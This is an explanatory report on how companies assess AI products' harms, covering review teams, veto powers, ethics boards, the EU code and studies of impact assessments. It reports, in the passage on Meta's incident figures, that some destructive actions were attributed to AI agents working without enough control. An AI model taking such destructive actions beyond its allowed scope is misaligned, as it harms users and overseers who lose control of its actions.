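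An earlier stage of the same study comes closer to testing variety of roles, though only among simulated people. Under the ranking method that favoured unusual ideas, increasing the number of fixed roles from five to 30 raised the novelty of the proposed risks from 2.36 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. However, the researchers scored only risks that matched one the practitioners had already identified, so a completely new idea couldn't count. For example, one of the most novel entries was a simulated parent's worry that people would rely on the chatbot too much, but the practitioners' list already included social alienation from overreliance.

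Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated people can become caricatures of marginalised groups, and that companies must not present their output to regulators as evidence from real stakeholders. The method seems sensible as a warm-up, and the interview company could run it the night before a workshop so that members don't spend the first hour on privacy. But a language model simulating a candidate who stammers only draws on what people have written about stammering, and the exercise won't reveal that the software cuts candidates off.

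### Are longer lists better?

The argument for long lists is that a team can't rate or reduce a harm that nobody has written down. But each entry takes time to discuss, and five minor risks can distract a team from one serious one. The interview company would be better off with a list of 16 harms that includes the long silences than with a list of 21 that omits them.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* provides some evidence on quality as well as quantity. The researchers asked ten teams, 54 people in total, to consider either a companion chatbot or a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, group ideas and find real incidents. Five outside raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation the teams proposed.

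The chatbot teams listed 48% more items with the assistant, and the raters found those items more plausible and easier to use, though mostly no more original. For the kidney system, the quality of the items was mostly about the same. The paper reports 22% more items for that system, but its counts (138 against 98) give an increase of 41%.

The 48% increase in the chatbot teams' total came mostly from benefits and mitigations. The number of benefits more than doubled, from 29 to 68, and mitigations rose from 54 to 78, while risks rose by only a fifth, from 80 to 96.

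This may help explain another result. After the workshop, members of the assisted chatbot teams were less anxious about the product (1.8 against 2.5 on a five-point scale) and more comfortable using it or recommending it to friends and family (2.7 against 2.0). They may have had good reason, since they had found more ways to prevent harm, or they may have felt reassured because they had spent the session reading about benefits and solutions. One participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions.

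The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no team had to decide whether to release anything and nobody built the chatbot. It does show that producing a longer assessment can make people like a product more. A company that wants its review team to stay sceptical could have one group list the harms and another list the benefits.

### Bringing in the people affected

Software companies already consult outside stakeholders, but mainly for commercial reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) found this by comparing 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The interview company has a reason to consult recruiters, because their employers pay for the product, but little commercial reason to consult candidates, who pay nothing and can't choose a competitor.

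Candidates who do get a seat on the review team may find few tools to help them contribute. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, such as questionnaires and software. Most were for designers and developers, and few were for company leaders, users or affected communities. Only 36.3% showed any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even when a hypothetical case study counted as a check. A candidate who receives a form about model architecture will probably leave most of it blank. Letting her try the software under review and describe what went wrong would be more useful.

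A company can also easily consult people and then ignore them. A draft grading scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tries to prevent this by assessing both how many of the relevant groups a team has engaged and how much of their feedback it has used. A team gets a high grade if it has "meaningfully incorporated" most of the "useful and valid" input. This is better than counting meetings, but somebody has to decide which input is valid, and the company has an interest in that decision. If the company had to reply in writing to each comment, an outside assessor could at least see what it had rejected and why.

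Participation has limits even when a company means well. A candidate who stammers can explain what the interview is like but can't tell whether the language model gives thousands of other people lower scores because of their accents. Someone who is paid to attend meetings for years may also come to see the product as the company does. This is a reason to change the outside members from time to time, although new members will need to learn how the system works.

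### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. According to Global News' coverage, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document recorded approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist. Yet it allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

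Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples involving children were wrong and contrary to company policy, and that Meta had removed them. It did so after Reuters asked about them.

The case shows that approval from several disciplines, even including an ethicist, doesn't guarantee a good result. It doesn't show that mixed teams are useless, because nobody knows what a team of engineers alone would have approved. The document was also a set of rules for chatbots, not an impact assessment, and the reporting doesn't establish that the approvers ever discussed it together. Because it was 200 pages long, the lawyers may have checked only whether the rules were legal and the engineers only whether they were workable, in which case Meta had no joint review.

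The departments that Global News lists also differ more in expertise than in interests, since all of them belonged to a company that wanted people to use its chatbots. The list includes no parents, teenagers or outside specialists in child development, any of whom would probably have objected to the passage at once.

But the rule described the behaviour in plain words, so finding the harm can't have been the main difficulty. The same document prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Its writers had evidently thought about children and sexual content but allowed too much, and a longer brainstorming session wouldn't have fixed that.

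Internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta became public in January 2026. They suggest that some employees had seen related dangers well before the story broke. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the head of child safety policy wrote in January 2024 that offering adults romantic AI characters who are under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. The global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block these characters. In March 2024, another employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

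Meta says the state picked out documents to give a misleading picture. Its spokesman argues that the documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. The filing cites no messages written by Zuckerberg himself, so it relies on other people's accounts of his views. The messages are about product decisions in early 2024, and Reuters doesn't report whether the same safety staff reviewed the standards document. If the employees' accounts are accurate, though, Meta already had staff who recognised this kind of harm and objected. In that case, a more varied team would have made little difference unless somebody had to act on its objections.

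## What authority should the review team have?

The Meta employees who wanted parental controls on chatbots could argue for them, but apparently they couldn't delay the product. A company that sets up a review team therefore has to decide what happens when the team objects.

### From advice to a veto

Suppose the interview company's review team objects to selling the software because careless rejection by recruiters still scores 12. The company could have set up the team in any of these ways:

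| Authority | What happens after the objection | Who appoints and dismisses members | What members can see | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The product manager can sell it anyway | The product manager | What the product team sends them | The product manager |
| Required sign-off | The product waits until the team approves it | The head of risk | The full assessment and the test results | The head of risk |
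| Veto | The company can't sell the product | The board of directors, which can dismiss members only for misconduct | Anything they ask for, including interviews with staff | The board of directors |
| Veto with a recorded override | The chief executive can release it by giving written reasons | The board of directors, on the same terms | The same | The chief executive, with a copy of every override to the board |

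The company could combine these features differently, for example by showing an advisory team all the test results. But a team that can block products needs more protection than one that only advises, because a manager who wants to launch a product has more reason to remove reviewers who can block it.

A required sign-off and a veto differ mainly in what happens when the team does nothing. A product that needs a sign-off waits until the team approves it. Under a veto, it goes on sale unless the team acts in time, so an understaffed team will let products through without reviewing them. If sign-offs are required, understaffing causes a queue, and reviewers come under pressure to approve products quickly. A sign-off also does little to help if a product manager can respond to a refusal by going to a more lenient reviewer.

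It is hard for a company to give its review team an absolute veto. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that senior management can disband an internal board, and that making its decisions legally binding is very difficult, if not impossible. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the company can still ignore a decision and accept liability for breaking the contract. Without such a contract, a board has to rely on pressure. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave.

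For most companies, a veto with a recorded override is probably the best of the four. Senior managers who want to release a product will usually find a way around the reviewers, and it is better if they have to do so in writing. The interview company's chief executive would have to sign a statement that the software was going on sale despite the score of 12, which would be awkward to explain if a rejected candidate later sued. However, overrides could become routine, or managers could talk reviewers out of objecting. Schuett and colleagues suggest that overriding an ethics board's decision could require the same majority of directors as the board's own vote. If eight of the board's ten members voted to stop a product, 80% of the directors would have to vote for release.

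An override is harder to defend when a single mistake could kill many people, since written reasons don't help much afterwards. It would make sense for a frontier developer to rule out overrides for its most severe risks. Developers currently make that choice themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

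### The three lines model

Many large organisations divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". At the interview company, the first line would be the head of product and the engineers, who build the software and so are responsible for its risks and have to fix them. The second line would be a risk manager, a lawyer and a security specialist, who help the engineers assess the risks and challenge their conclusions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. An auditor might find, for example, that someone lowered a likelihood rating from 3 to 2 the day before launch without any new test, but wouldn't rate the harms again.

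The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* applies the model to AI developers. The research team is the first line, and its head reports to the chief executive. The second line includes risk, legal, security and technical safety staff under a chief risk officer, who reports to the board of directors or its risk committee. The risk officer can therefore reach the board when the chief executive disagrees.

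A review team with members from several disciplines fits best in the second line. It shouldn't write the whole assessment for the engineers, who might then treat the harms as somebody else's problem. Schuett and colleagues similarly warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it. Anyone who helped write an assessment shouldn't audit it later.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares three things an auditor could examine. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive, can delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, falls in the middle. Auditing governance means checking who can approve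 a release, who can override an objection and whether warnings reach the board. It is the cheapest of the three, and its results last longest.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. Internal audit is therefore a poor substitute for someone who can stop a particular release, although it can show that no release is ever stopped. Developers already pay outside evaluators to test specific models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks the wider organisation in this way.

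### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice has a similar division of labour for models with systemic risk. Under Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code allocate four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Place in the three lines model | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | First line | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
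| Support and monitoring: helping with risk management, checking it and conducting risk assessments | Second line | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the process is adequate | Third line | A chief audit executive with an internal audit team, and outside auditors where appropriate |
| Oversight: supervising the whole process | Above the three lines | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body |

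The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Otherwise, a head of research could be responsible for challenging her own decisions. The code treats a company that follows the whole pattern as having met the requirement, but a company can also divide the work in another way that suits its structure. The requirements are lighter for small and medium-sized developers. For example, one board member can handle oversight, and the board can review the process periodically without an audit team.

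Companies also promise to give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is important because a risk officer who has to borrow the research team's computers to test a model can't test it if that team objects. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no demotions or bad performance reviews for people who report risks to the authorities.

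The European Commission published a report on Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification. The report covers the wording, related law and purpose of the rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set out priorities and a detailed checklist for companies. Developers' safety frameworks must describe how they allocate responsibilities, so the AI Office can compare those descriptions with what developers do.

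Commitment 8 of the code doesn't explicitly give any of the four roles the power to stop a release. A chief risk officer could have a large budget and full access to the model and still only give advice. Elsewhere, the code refers to "required approvals" under a company's governance procedures, but the company writes those procedures. A developer that wants its risk officer to have a veto will have to include that power in its framework.

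*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists underdeveloped corporate governance among its main findings, and many of the frameworks it reviewed contained little on the subject. This should be one of the easier weaknesses to fix, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. AI companies can give a risk officer direct access to the board without the new methods that measuring a frontier model's risks may require.

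### Designing an ethics board

Some companies add an ethics board, a group meant to promote ethical behaviour by the company. Schuett and colleagues divide the board's design into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

A board could advise directors on strategy, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or protect whistleblowers. These jobs require different people. A board that meets four times a year can discuss whether the company should accept military contracts, but it can't check the test results for every new model or respond within a week to an engineer who has found a safety flaw and been told to keep quiet.

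The main structural choice is whether the board is inside or outside the company. Employees know whom to ask and can understand the technical details, but they may hurt their careers by giving an unwelcome opinion. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they take longer to learn what is going on. To protect the independence of its Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Meta appointed the trustees, so it still had some influence over the choice of members.

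Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could. It is a limited precedent for AI review teams, because overruling the removal of one post affects Meta much less than stopping a product would.

The rules for removing members can matter as much as the rules for appointing them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and that disagreement with a member's decisions never count as a reason. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. This makes their positions reasonably secure, though a member who wants another term may still think about who decides on renewals.

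Rules that look like formalities can also take away a board's power. If the board can meet only when the company calls a meeting, the company can announce a product before the board discusses it. If a ten-member board needs a two-thirds majority of all its members to object, seven have to agree, so when three are absent, a single dissenter can block the objection.

### Google in 2019 and Axon in 2022

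Google's eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Employees started petitions to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

The council's collapse shows how much the first appointments matter. It isn't evidence about whether advice works, because the council never reviewed anything. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose the initial members. Such a committee might have noticed employees' opposition before the announcement. The collapse also shows that a company can close an advisory body as soon as it causes trouble.

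Axon, which makes Tasers, is a better test because its ethics board had existed for three years. The company's directors appointed the board's 11 members, who held two official meetings a year and had other contact in between. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly.

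Board members who resign in public can put pressure on a company, especially over a product as alarming as an armed drone in a school. But they can only do it once, and afterwards the company has no experienced board to consult about the next product. Axon replaced its board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. The old board had expertise, independence and the ability to speak in public, but it had no right to be told about the drones before everyone else.

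For ordinary release decisions, early access probably matters more than complete independence. A risk officer who attends product meetings can object while the product is still easy to change, whereas an outside board may not see it until the advertisements are ready. Outsiders are more useful when the company has a strong stake in the outcome, for example when its most profitable product is also its most harmful. A company can get some of the benefits of both early access and independence by letting internal reviewers take their objections to an outside board without management's permission.

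### Meta automates its reviews

For years, risk assessors had to approve Meta's product changes before the company could release them to billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to the internal documents they obtained, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team would confirm that it had met the requirements and then launch. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, for instance when the risks were new or the team wanted advice. EMARKETER cites an earlier report in The Information that privacy teams might also lose the authority to delay a launch.

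Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. In an interview described in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applies them and sends anything they don't cover to a person.

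Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts differ more over what to call the process than over how it works. It matters more who decides that a project is low-risk. According to the documents, product teams would decide whether to ask for a manual review, and Meta was considering automation even for AI safety and risks to young people. In the three lines model, this moves much of the second line's authority to the first. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Even a conscientious engineer may answer "no" to a question about risks to children because she hasn't thought of any.

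There is also a good case for automation. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts used to spend hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could begin. Software can apply a simple rule about deleting data consistently to every product, while a tired reviewer may forget it. If the company uses the saved time on difficult cases, scrutiny could improve.

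Meta used at least some of the savings to reduce its staff. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) dates the cuts in its risk organisation to 23 October 2025. They reportedly affected more than 100 people (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). In a memo quoted in the Radical Compliance article, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, said the company didn't "need as many roles".

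Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described the new system the following March. AI usually does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and writes that the system finds risks earlier and leads to much better results. Protti doesn't say how often the AI misses a risk that a person would have caught, so outsiders can't judge these claims.

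Some outside constraints remain. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required privacy reviews at Meta since 2012, and the documents say that the company's Irish headquarters will still make decisions about products and data in the EU. A committee of Meta's board also oversees privacy and product compliance. Meta's *Privacy progress* says that this committee meets at least quarterly. It can therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the reviews itself.

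### What can a company safely speed up?

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that RADAR, a related system that approves changes to Meta's computer code, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused serious incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. However, RADAR is designed to select low-risk changes, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The result suggests that Meta is good at recognising safe code. It is less informative about product reviews, because a feature can encourage children to talk to strangers even if its code works perfectly.

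Later figures from Meta are also hard to interpret. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation into the company's wider use of AI, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. Code changes rose by 220% over a year, and new or updated features that reached users rose by 36%. If these figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per feature hardly changed. Users are affected by the total number of incidents, which rose. The summary doesn't connect the increase to the automated risk reviews, and it attributes some destructive actions to AI agents working without enough control.

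Meta's use of AI to moderate posts shows why average accuracy isn't enough. The company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints that AI moderation handles nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true if the systems do well on the many easy cases and badly on the few difficult ones. The same could happen in risk reviews, where the difficult cases matter most.

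Auditing a sample of automated decisions helps, but it can miss rare problems. Suppose a company automates 27,000 reviews a year, and 27 of the projects have a serious flaw that the software overlooked. If auditors check 500 projects at random, there is about a 60% chance that they will find none of the 27. They would do better to check a much larger share of the projects that involve children, health or new uses of AI, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

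The interview company could automatically approve a new button colour or a corrected spelling mistake, and require a sign-off for anything that might change a candidate's score. The review team should write the rule that separates the two, and should be able to examine any project more closely. If the product team wrote the rule, an update to the language model could easily be approved automatically too.

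## Do impact assessments change what companies build?

Even a review team that can stop a release is only worth having if its work leads to better products. An impact assessment can succeed in four ways, which might look like this at the interview company:

| Kind of success | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People foresee more harms | The team notices that the software takes a long silence for the end of an answer | Compare lists of harms from teams with and without an assessment |
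| The design changes | An engineer allows longer pauses | Compare the product before and after |
| A release stops or waits | The product stays off the market until the pauses work | Count refusals and delays |
| Fewer people get hurt | Fewer candidates who stammer miss out on a job they should have got | Follow up real candidates |

Success of one kind doesn't guarantee the next. The engineer may be too busy to change the pauses, or longer pauses may not help much because the language model also scores repeated syllables poorly. The purpose of assessments is to prevent harm, but that effect is the hardest to measure, and researchers have mostly studied the first two.

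### Do assessments help people foresee harms?

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested impact assessments with 38 students in an AI ethics elective. During one 80-minute online class, students were randomly assigned to teams of three or four, each with a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Each team filled in one of three real templates: Microsoft's form, the Canadian government's scored questionnaire, or a form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed a version that conducts first-round job interviews.

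The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about uses of generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Of the 19 students who changed their rating, 15 became more concerned.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, because the sample was small and they regarded the numbers as only suggestive. A sign test on the 15 increases and four decreases gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as significant. But that test assumes the students answered independently, and teammates had just discussed the same product. The study also had no comparison group. An hour's conversation about what could go wrong, without any form, might have worried the students just as much.

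The students' specific concerns are more informative. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their top three concerns, and nobody who had used another form did. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, became concerned about children. Both results suggest that people tend to think about what a form asks about.

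A harm that the form doesn't mention may get less attention. One student complained that the Canadian questionnaire had no questions about accessibility or about groups that a system might harm disproportionately. A team that used that version for interview software could easily have overlooked candidates who stammer. The Canadian government has since added questions about accessibility.

Some students also listed job losses from automation and the need for audit trails, which nobody had mentioned beforehand. More students proposed specific measures than before, but several found the forms vague about what to do once they had identified a harm. One noted that the Canadian questionnaire mostly asked whether a procedure for handling a problem existed, without specifying what the procedure should contain. Students whose product was the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms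 didn't fit a product with no fixed use.

Johnson and Heidari are academics who were testing other organisations' forms, so they had little reason to favour one. The accounting firm PwC partly funded their work. The use of students is a bigger concern, because people who choose a course on AI ethics may be unusually willing to reflect on harms, and the students had no launch date to meet.

*AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes a trial run by Open Loop, a policy programme that Facebook started and supports. Open Loop wrote a mock law requiring an impact assessment and recruited ten start-ups based in Europe or with important operations there. Over the first three weeks, the companies read the law, simulated an assessment of one of their own products and commented on the experience. In the fourth and last week, they received a playbook with step-by-step instructions,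 a list of values, and examples of harms and mitigations. Two companies took part only in the first week, before the assessments began.

With only the law to guide them, most companies found risks in how their systems worked, such as biased data or poor performance. They identified wider effects on people and society much less often. The playbook helped several of them find more risks. Rogervoice, which makes a phone service for deaf people, realised that it had little voice data for certain ages and accents and might serve some users worse. RiAtlas, which makes a system for monitoring patients, realised that insurers could use its results to tailor their policies to individual patients. All the participants said they would revise their assessments.

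A company can promise to revise a document without changing its product, and the trial didn't require any company to change one. The companies also did less well on the later steps. Before they had the playbook, all of them considered the impact on the people concerned, but only 60% identified possible mitigations and 40% assessed the likely effects of those mitigations. The report's percentages for these steps are all multiples of 20, but neither 60% nor 40% of eight companies is a whole number, so either only five answered or the figures are heavily rounded.

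Facebook and a consulting firm designed and ran the trial, which matters most for its recommendations. The report advises lawmakers to have companies follow a set procedure to determine whether a use is high-risk, instead of classifying uses by sector in advance. It came out in January 2021, while the EU was preparing the AI Act. Facebook had an interest in the procedure because it was more flexible, and the trial couldn't show that it was better because no company tried classifying uses by sector. The finding that companies overlooked effects on society is more credible, since it counts against leaving everything to them.

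Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review provides better evidence that reviewers can notice risks a project's own team misses. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme write at least a page about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. If the programme wants to fund the project, at least two professors with different backgrounds read the statement, and the researchers get no money until the review is complete.

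In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the reviewers raised an ethical issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Researchers wrote most often about unrepresentative data or users, and reviewers about harms to particular groups. This evidence comes from the written statements and comments rather than from anyone's memory or opinion of the process. But reviewers who have to comment will usually find something, and nobody checked afterwards whether the issues were important.

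### Do designs change?

Stanford researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered the survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. If none of the other 12 projects changed, the share for all 35 would be just under 40%.

The interviews that followed are more useful, because "influenced" can mean very little. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One engineering team made privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application, after a strong reaction from the reviewers. Another project changed how it worked with local experts. Six other people, whose projects had barely started, expected an effect later, and five saw no change. The remaining person said the reviewers' advice on data collection could have made a difference, but the team had already collected its data.

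The review process had to change to produce these results. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific countermeasures. Some of the resulting promises are easy to check. For example, when reviewers asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the research team committed to designing the tutors on the assumption that a teacher is in the room.

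Other promises were weaker. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This may encourage others to copy the protections, but an employer can ignore them.

Bernstein and colleagues designed and ran the review, so they had a reason to want it to succeed. They reduced this conflict of interest by having people from outside the review panel and the funding programme conduct the interviews. But they don't know how the researchers would have designed their projects without the review. A few participants had applied to the programme because of the review, and these people were probably already more careful than average.

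*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest evidence from inside a company. It analyses 107 assessments and eight interviews at a large audio-streaming platform, which supported the research. The paper doesn't name the platform, but two of the five authors work at Spotify, a third used to direct Spotify's work on algorithmic impact, and the acknowledgements thank Spotify's staff.

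Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about each system, with help from a trained representative. The systems recommended music and podcasts or managed subscriptions, so most of them probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act. They can still affect people's incomes. One model, for example, made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Teams also worried that errors could end a genuine user's subscription.

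Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with several changes:

- The company set up formal projects that improved recommendations and search.
- It had better data for tracking the platform's effects.
- Teams reduced their use of data to what they needed for a better product, going beyond what privacy rules required.
- Teams added safety mechanisms so that their systems wouldn't promote content unintentionally.
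- The results informed the company's work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive content.

These are changes to real products, which neither the classroom study nor Open Loop can show. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or give measurements from before and after the assessments. A streaming company improves its recommendations all the time, so to find out how much the assessments contributed, the researchers would have needed a comparison with similar teams that didn't do them.

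Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that assessments don't always produce solutions, or the momentum to carry them out. They sort the obstacles into three groups:

| Obstacle | What the teams reported | What it might look like at the interview company |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems and methods | Uncertainty about how to measure fairness, with no baselines or thresholds to show when a difference is too large | Candidates with some accents score 4% lower, and nobody knows whether that is enough to act on |
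| Infrastructure and operations | Old systems that the current team doesn't fully understand, missing data, and unclear responsibility when one team's system depends on another's | The team that scores answers can't get the speech recognition team to fix its errors |
| Resources and priorities | Too little time, too few engineers and competing commitments | The longer pauses wait behind a feature that a big customer wants |

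Better research could help with the first obstacle, but managers could do a lot about the other two. Teams struggled to prioritize this work until it was among the company's official goals. Telling people that assessments were the right thing to do didn't always motivate them. Achievable tasks and recognition from senior staff worked better. Ashar and colleagues also recommend including the work in performance reviews.

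The reported obstacles are probably more reliable than the reported benefits, because staff who run an assessment programme have a reason to present it as useful but little reason to exaggerate its problems. The company also chose which systems to assess, mostly based on what its product teams considered high priority, so the results may not apply to systems those teams thought unimportant.

### Do reviews stop releases?

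None of the four studies so far reports that a review kept a product off the market. At Stanford, the panel asked for a further response on 16 of 41 proposals, including all six large ones, and eventually supported all 41. The funding programme had kept the right to make the final decision.

A refusal rate of zero could mean that the panel was too lenient, or that researchers improved their projects to get the funding. Similarly, a company that has never stopped a product may have excellent engineers or powerless reviewers. Looking at what happens when a reviewer objects can show which explanation is right.

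Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, report on 2023 interviews with 26 people in the US who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay a launch or remove a popular feature. Many interviewees didn't know much about how product teams used their findings.

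One applied scientist joined a major project three months before launch, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. The scientist summarised the message they received as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Reviews changed some products. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused to limit a feature it saw as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Companies with formal release procedures insisted on essential changes before launch and postponed those that would take longer. Product teams tended to prefer quick fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems.

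Some interviewees knew about problems in generative AI products before release, but their companies didn't prioritize fixing them, and the problems later made the news. In those cases, a better template for finding harms would have made little difference.

The law was the most effective argument for changing a product. Ethics staff also had some success when they could present a problem as one of product quality, or when the company was already in a public crisis. One product manager said it was virtually impossible to get a fairness fix approved if it significantly hurt the product and carried no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because companies do little ethics work that doesn't reduce legal risk, improve the product or help with a public crisis. Problems that affect small groups are particularly hard to get fixed. For example, longer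 pauses in interview software would help a small number of candidates, who don't pay for the software, so disability law is probably the best argument for adding them.

Two of the three researchers were at Princeton and one was at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, so they had no product to defend. Their interviewees were less neutral. Several had been laid off, and specialists may remember the arguments they lost better than the ones they won. The researchers didn't set out to interview the product teams, who might have called some of the ethics teams' demands impractical.

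The wider research supports much of what these people said. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people working on AI in industry. In the earlier studies, work on fairness and other ethical problems depended largely on individual enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 have more often described established fairness tests, specialist jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards.

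More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. People described deadlines that left time for only superficial tests, and some feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking. These findings are compatible with the growth in formal processes, because a company can require an assessment for every release without giving anyone time to act on it.

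The figure of 120 indicates that the complaint is common in research findings, but it doesn't measure what share of companies neglect this work. Researchers in such studies often ask about obstacles, and several studies may cover the same few large companies. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they were partly reviewing their own work. But the conclusion about low priority is unflattering to their industry, so their employer's interests probably don't explain it.

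### Are fewer people hurt?

None of the five studies of particular assessments or reviews measured whether fewer people were harmed. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Who conducted it | Harms foreseen | Design changes | Releases stopped | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Heidari | Academics testing others' forms | Students' answers before and after | – | – | – |
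| Andrade and Kontschieder | A programme that Facebook supports | Companies' own reports | – | – | – |
| Bernstein and colleagues | The designers of the review | Reviewers' written comments | Researchers' own reports | Number of refusals (zero) | – |
| Ashar and colleagues | Mostly current and former Spotify staff | Teams' written assessments | The paper's list, without counts | – | – |
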